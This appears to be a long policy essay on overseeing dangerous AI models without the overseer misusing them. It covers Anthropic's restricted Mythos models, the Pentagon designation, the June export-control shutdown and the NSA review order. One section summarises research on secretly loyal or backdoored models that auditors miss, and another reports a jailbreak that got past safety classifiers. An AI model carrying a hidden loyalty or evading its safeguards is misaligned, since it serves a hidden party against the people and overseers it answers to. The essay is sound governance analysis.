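# How to oversee dangerous AI without giving the overseer its capabilities

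## The two failures an oversight design has to prevent

AI oversight means checking what an AI system can do and stopping its release or use when the danger is too great. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Some of these can now find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and some may help people build weapons. By April 2026 one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock (2026) observed in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that a company could probably have legally released a model like that to the public without warning.

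The skill that makes such a model dangerous also has good uses, since a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, just as an intruder has to find it before exploiting it. Many people therefore want an outside authority, usually a government, to test new models and hold back the unsafe ones. But an authority with enough access to do this can also use the model for its own purposes.

### What there is to control

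A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. Training, the process that sets the numbers, is the expensive part. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

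Most users have no access to a model's weights. They send requests to a model running on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids these controls and can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals.

Copies of a model's weights are very hard to recover. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer shares the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop the spread, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove that all of them have been deleted. An overseer therefore has to act before release. For the same reason, if the overseer ever held a copy itself,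 the public would have to take its word that it no longer had one.

Defining which models to check is hard. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should write the definition and keep it up to date, since amending a statute takes too long. The drawback is that the agency then has a say in whom it oversees.

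An overseer needs access to the model, staff with the expertise to use that access, and the legal authority to suspend or restrict the model (stop power). Access lets it run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* calls this combination supervision, in which public servants have strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on what they learn. Expertise is the scarcest of the three. According to Winter and Bullock, private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Britain funds its AI Security Institute at roughly ten times the level of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

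Unfortunately, everything on that list is also useful to an overseer with other plans.

### The release test and the capture test

An oversight design has to pass two tests, one for each way it can fail. It passes the release test if it stops anyone from releasing or using a dangerous model without checks. It passes the capture test if it stops the overseer from using the model's capabilities, or control over access to them, for its own ends.

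A government that moved every frontier model into one state laboratory might pass the release test but would fail the capture test badly. Publishing all the weights would prevent any official from having a monopoly, but it would fail the release test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of possible routes to catastrophe, makes the general point that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. The outcome depends on things like accountability and whether anyone can contest a decision.

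An overseer can go wrong by four routes.

- Using the model: an intelligence agency receives a model for testing and also runs it against its own targets.
- Keeping the findings: testers discover that a model can break into a common operating system, and their agency saves the flaw for its own break-ins instead of telling the manufacturer.
- Rationing access: an official clears a friendly company's model within days and leaves a critic's waiting for months.
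- Taking the weights: an agency demands a full copy for testing and never gives it up.

The conditions for the first failure, capture, already exist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a July 2026 post, notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency, which also spies on foreign networks, leads the testing under this arrangement. The same post cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. Neither use came about through oversight, so neither is an example of capture, but they do suggest that a state with access to a frontier model will find uses for it.

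Access has already served as leverage too, though again outside any testing regime. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Department of War responded by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* calls this retaliation. Winter and Bullock, who want the state to build its capacity, also think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they add that in a real emergency, one might want the executive to be able to shut a company out of defence supply chains quickly.

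Capture in this sense differs from the older complaint that a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates, which is better called industry capture. Industry capture mostly threatens the release test, because a regulator that serves developers will approve their models without proper scrutiny. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* addresses a related conflict of interest, which arises when developers pick their own safety auditors. It proposes that developers buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

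The remedies differ as well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a public early-warning system for AI risk, treats the two dangers under separate headings. It prescribes cooling-off periods for staff, panels with members from several interests, and technical experts inside the agency to guard against incumbent firms. To prevent abuse by the state, it prescribes limits on what the agency may collect and for what purpose, oversight boards, and powers that lapse unless renewed. The two sets of remedies can conflict, because in-house experts make an agency less dependent on industry but also better able to exploit what it finds.

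### How AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most developed argument for worrying about capture. It starts from the fact that coups have always needed people. Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that the plotters in a military coup have to convince the rest of the army that the outcome is already settled. A tenth of the forces can be enough if the others cannot tell what their colleagues think. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Soldiers or officials may refuse to go along with either kind of coup, as several South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

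Advanced AI could weaken that brake in three ways.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems replace the staff of an institution and obey one person at the top. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so requiring military systems to follow the commander's orders sounds reasonable. But the designers may never decide what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law. Davidson thinks current US law might well allow robots that simply obey the president.

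A secret loyalty is a hidden version of the same thing. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* distinguishes it from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, while a secretly loyal model advances somebody's interests whenever it can. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, a chief executive whose company has automated its own research orders the AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation builds it into the next, and eventually an army buys the resulting models. Outside auditors may miss the loyalty because they have weaker tools than the company or never see the training data. Davidson and colleagues grant that slipping a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025.

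Exclusive access is the most relevant to oversight. The danger comes from the gap between the people with the best systems and everyone else, because rivals with equal capabilities could keep one another in check. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers. AI that speeds up AI research could let one developer get far ahead, and a government might merge the rest for security. Access also narrows within each project. Developers will probably keep the strongest hacking and weapons skills from the public, and perhaps from most of their own employees, while a chief executive or head of state can demand an exemption. Restricting access therefore helps a design pass the release test, but it also makes capture more worthwhile by widening the gap.

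The three reinforce one another. For instance, someone with sole use of the best research system could plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

According to the April 2025 report, all three factors depend on AI "much more advanced" than the systems of that date. It describes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Singular and secret loyalty also require governments and armies to hand real functions over to AI. No army is close to fully replacing its soldiers with robots. Hacking has advanced fastest, as Mythos Preview showed, and exclusive access to a strong hacking model requires neither robots nor an automated ministry. The full coup is still a forecast, and researchers disagree widely about whether and when the necessary systems will arrive. Breaking into political opponents' accounts with a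 model that nobody else may use would require far less advanced technology.

Davidson and colleagues propose some technical remedies, such as training models to refuse, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and securing the weights even against senior executives. Their institutional remedies mostly aim to prevent any one party from being the sole holder of anything important. They want developers to share dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, including auditors, public safety institutes, and both the executive and legislative branches, and they want more than one party to monitor how those capabilities are used. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely, buy military AI from several suppliers, and avoid merging development into one national project unless other dangers require it.

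How widely to share a capability depends on what it is. Strategic skills should generally be shared widely. Military skills should be shared narrowly, with several public bodies watching. Hacking skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems, under supervision by several parties. Without that supervision, a defender could quietly exploit a flaw instead of patching it, which closely matches the second route to capture.

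This programme has weaknesses. Each added party is another place from which a capability can leak, although supervised use through a developer's servers leaks less than a copy of the weights. The parties also have to be independent of one another. Three agencies that answer to the same president offer much less protection than three independent ones. The authors concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They reply that some, such as contract terms, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

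### The case for and against a strong state overseer

Keeping the overseer weak to guard against a coup would still leave the capability with a handful of companies, and Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. Company promises have not proved firm. Just Security reported that on 25 February 2026 Anthropic removed the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors pressed on.

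Anthropic has since asked for outside control. In June it called for governments to have the stop power described above (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Legislation in the United States had largely stalled by then. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that governments have "grave powers" which they should usually not use in haste. The worry is that Congress can take several years to act, and the technology changes completely in that time.

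States also have proper uses for these models, so an overseer that could never touch a dangerous one would be safe from temptation but of little use. A government has to defend its own networks, and a model that finds flaws is a good way to do it. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, places this in a long history of nation states absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers, to keep their monopoly on force. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. Even Forethought, in its July post, treats slower government adoption as a real drawback of new rules, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

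Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the power the government already has to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A related worry is that an agency given a new power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take both concerns seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list of recommendations. They still think it short-sighted to prevent overregulation by crippling the regulator, since an unprepared government is likely to act late, harshly and badly. In their judgment, reporting duties and better evaluations increase a state's ability to protect people more than its ability to threaten them.

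That seems right for reporting duties, but it is less convincing for evaluations of hacking ability, where a thorough test can leave the testers with a list of flaws they could exploit. Better evaluations therefore bring a greater risk of capture, and only rules about who sees the results can keep that risk from rising.

Fear of the state can become an excuse for having no rules, but safeguards against AI can also give the state too much power. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) study how a civilian government might lose practical control of the computers that run its AI. Their remedies include stop orders that no lower-level system can override and an independent way to recover control. They warn that these safeguards strengthen whoever holds them. Where an incumbent already dominates the other institutions, the safeguards could make the security services more obedient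 to the incumbent and harder for courts to check. Alarm about AI capture can also be used to justify surveillance, secrecy and emergency powers. The warning is plausible, but it is an argument and not a result of the paper, which works through a small model by hand and includes no experiment. Sahoo and Shenk would split the safeguards among several offices and give every emergency power an expiry date, though they admit that this may not help where the institutions have already been captured.

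Asterisk argues from the same worry that AI law should be written to work under whoever holds office next. President Biden's executive order on AI did not outlast the first week of the Trump administration, and a regime that depends on a friendly executive will keep failing in this way. The article's example of a sturdier design is a whistleblower bill that would let an employee go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not ruled within 180 days. A hostile department could delay a case but could not keep it from being heard. The article also acknowledges that spreading authority across many bodies slows down good policy as well as bad.

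### What to ask of any design

Most of the disagreement above depends on details that the word "oversight" doesn't specify. Two agencies with identical mandates can pose quite different dangers if one tests models on the developer's servers and the other keeps its own copy. Five questions help identify these details.

- Who holds the weights? A party with its own copy can run the model in private. Some designs split the keys so that no single holder can.
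- Who sees the findings, and does anyone have to pass them on to the people who can fix the flaw?
- Who can stop a model, and on what evidence?
- Who can overrule them, both when they block a safe model and when they clear a dangerous one?
- What happens if one office is in bad hands? Somebody outside that office has to be able to notice, and to do something about it without its permission.

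## Anthropic's restricted models and the government order that took them offline

In the spring of 2026 those five questions had short answers. Anthropic held the weights of what was probably the best hacking model, and it alone decided who could use the model. No law set criteria for that decision. In June the US government overrode the company with an unpublished letter, probably under an export control law. Nobody had designed either arrangement as a system of oversight, so the case is a baseline for deliberate designs.

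### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model had found. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this kind of work without human steering. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output before it released a model of this class, and it did not have them yet.

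So Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Partners reach the model through Anthropic's service or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

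Anthropic says its partners share what they learn "to the extent they're able", and it promised a public report within 90 days. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that hides the contents but lets anyone check later that the text has not changed. A hash can prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw on a certain date. It does not oblige the company to tell the manufacturer, although Anthropic says it reports flaws and reveals the details after a fix.

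The restriction failed on its first day. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private Discord channel, who gather information on unreleased AI models, had been using Mythos Preview since the announcement. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Fortune (2026) traces their knowledge of that pattern to an earlier leak from Mercor, an AI training company. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group got Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps defend federal networks.

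Later that month Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity. This account comes from an anonymous administration official who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic thus disputed the capacity concern but not the objection itself. The capacity argument deserves some suspicion because the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos by then, which gave the government its own reason to limit how many others could use it.

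On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme anyway, by more than it had first planned. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, in addition to roughly 50 existing ones. The company said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. How the two sides settled the objection is unclear.

The same announcement contains the closest thing to a selection rule. A partner qualified only if a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. The announcement doesn't mention any way for an organisation to appeal if Anthropic turns it down.

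This could only be a stopgap. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such advanced tools, too many to pick by hand. In October it moved the partners into a programme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work.

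### The supply-chain-risk designation

While the White House was objecting to the longer list, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, its main family of models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded a clause permitting all lawful uses instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

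The most detailed record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February and gave them three days to accept the clause. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declaring its services essential to national security and compelling it to provide them. Calling the company a supply-chain risk seems hard to reconcile with calling its services essential.

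Amodei publicly refused on Anthropic's behalf on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

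The Pentagon relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of the military code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The courts reached opposite results.

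Lin ruled on the first statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to unrebutted evidence, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, or see what the military asks it. The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin found that the designation and the wider bans were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had some kind of hearing first, and that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a risk.

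On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so a supplier can count as a risk for openly enforcing a contract. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

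Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon has a ruling in its favour on the narrower ban, which covers use of Claude by the military, and by its contractors when they do Pentagon work.

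The Pentagon has a reasonable complaint. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be impractical in a war. But the obvious remedy is to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

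A designation like this is a purchasing decision and does not stop anyone else from releasing or using a model. It still bears on the capture test because the lawsuit revealed that Anthropic could not see or block forbidden uses of the military's copies of Claude, which left the contract as the only safeguard. The government disliked a term of that contract and responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from much of its market. It still needed the technology, however. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos.

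### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same successor model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, went to everyone. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling a dangerous hacking request. Anthropic said at launch that some jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past such defences, would probably always exist.

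Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models, found one within days. Nolan (2026) describes what followed in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. The administration and Anthropic then spoke by phone, and a source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier notice of any threat. The models stayed online, and a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon.

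Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, and would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

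The government did not publish the letter, so its legal basis must be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that some activity now needs a licence because it may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It can send them quickly and without issuing a public rule, but using one against every foreign national in the world was new.

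The order that took the models offline was also a sharp change in policy. Ten days earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return for a selected group. The group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

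Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
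- Anthropic notifies the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It sets up teams for joint research and supplies computing power for government testing.
- It works towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it is unclear whether the government demanded any of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic was badly placed to refuse any demands, because its best product was offline and, as Bove notes, it had just filed to go public.

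### Security scare or retaliation

According to *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of press reports by The Executive Brief, Amazon had a working technique, and a White House official said that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that five other companies had also found a way to access the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*,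 also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a much stronger reason for the order, but no evidence for it has come out, and Anthropic says officials did not bring it up.

Anthropic's reply was easier to check. Its staff gave the same task to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model they tried could do that too, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic was judging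 its own product, and a later jailbreak could still be harmful, which is presumably what worried the officials.

The case for retaliation is circumstantial. The same administration had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, and a court later found that blacklisting retaliatory. Commerce took no action against OpenAI, although GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* noted that the order also did not cover GPT-5.5 Cyber, a rival model built to find vulnerabilities, and quoted a post in which the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote that some things are "more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

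Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The original warning came from one of Anthropic's business partners, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which suggests the motive was not retaliation. An official also told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, which would explain why only one company got a letter. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness.

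The government seems somewhat more likely to have mishandled a real security scare than to have planned a reprisal. Both could have played a part, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic had less patience when Amodei asked for more time. But the government gave no reasons that an outsider could test, and officials disagreed about what would end the ban. Sacks said Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security apparatus, which Anthropic could not do.

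### How the two arrangements score

Glasswing only partly passes the release test. Anthropic held back a dangerous model that it could probably have sold, and its partners fixed a lot of software in the meantime. But the limit was voluntary and flawed from the first day, and nothing would bind a competitor that built an equivalent model a few months later.

On the capture test, Anthropic itself is the main concern. It kept unrestricted use of the model, learned of thousands of flaws before anyone else, and decided which firms could repair their products early. There is no sign that it abused these advantages, but no outside body had the power to find out or to overrule it, except the government, which acted by letter.

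The June order is evidence that the US government can stop a model within roughly a day of a warning. That speed counts for a lot on the release test, but the model had already been public for three days. Export control was also an odd way to stop it. The order was aimed at foreigners, and it stopped American users only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that could verify its users' citizenship could comply with a similar order and keep serving criminals who are US citizens. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to fix software.

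The order does badly on the capture test. Through the rationing route, one department privately decided which company needed a licence and, two weeks later, which organisations could have the model back. Nobody has shown that officials chose those organisations as a reward, but no published rule would have stopped them. The leverage also extends abroad. Nolan quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who observed that others can unplug the infrastructure they control.

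Anthropic had objected to a stop order without a proper procedure. The settlement that ended the dispute also gave government agencies earlier access to more of its future models. This should improve testing, but it also gives those agencies more chances to use the models or keep what they find, and none of the four commitments restricts either.

One possible remedy is an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A public scale would make an arbitrary order easier to spot, though it would be better written by someone other than the developers.

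Anthropic also wants governments to have the power to stop a model, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Defense One that the government needs the power to block a model in extraordinary situations, under clear rules that keep out "impulse and political favoritism". According to the Just Security analysis, Commerce may have nothing to use except more private letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

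## The US review of new models led by the National Security Agency

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a standing procedure for examining new models. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had not included one. The order gave the central decision to the NSA, which protects American military and intelligence networks. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for the models it now judges.

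### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests to measure how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination and must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but none of them can veto it.

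The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model next. Because the 30 days come before the partners' access, nobody outside the developer and the government needs to have the model during that period.

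An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks praised the shorter window because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The shorter window helps a voluntary scheme, since a long delay would give developers a reason to stay out, but it also leaves testers less time to find problems.

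Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a developer can decline the program but not the label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with its label would have to find another law to sue under.

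However, the label has no direct legal effect. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so the NSA could not use the order to stop the release of a model it considered extremely dangerous.

A separate section deals with the flaws that such models find. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA and others. The clearinghouse would confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate scanning so that teams do not duplicate each other's searches. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked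 for money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

### The order to adopt the best models

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They must also rewrite their purchasing rules to close the gap between what the public can use and what they can, and set up exchanges for sharing data and models between agencies.

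Another clause responds to the quarrel with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

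This clause has a good reason behind it, since no army wants a supplier to be able to turn off its equipment during a battle. But a developer's ability to cut off a customer is one of the few outside checks on misuse, and the memorandum tells agencies to remove it. The simplest way for them to comply is to run a copy of the model on government computers, which is close to taking the weights, the fourth route to capture.

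The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor free speech or embed ideological bias, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does rely on officials to police themselves, and it provides for a classified annex. It does not require agencies to keep models they receive for testing separate from the models they use in operations.

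### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the testing rules in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House then called the developers in for a meeting, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

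The order requires secrecy just for the benchmark, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the framework they agreed to. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. Outsiders, including smaller developers, researchers and allied governments, could not tell which models it covered, where the threshold lay or who the trusted partners were.

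There are decent reasons to hide the test questions. Developers could train their models to fail a public hacking test, and foreign spies might learn from the questions which weaknesses worry the NSA. But neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners, the limits on what agencies may do with a model, or the number of models tested. The order mentions requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use. These would presumably include any restriction on the agencies' own use of a model, but the public can't check whether one exists.

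It is also unclear how much testing has taken place. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* adds that he did not name the companies involved or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a developer's service, running a version on government machines, or testing a model against classified networks. An agency could misuse the model much more easily under some of these arrangements than others.

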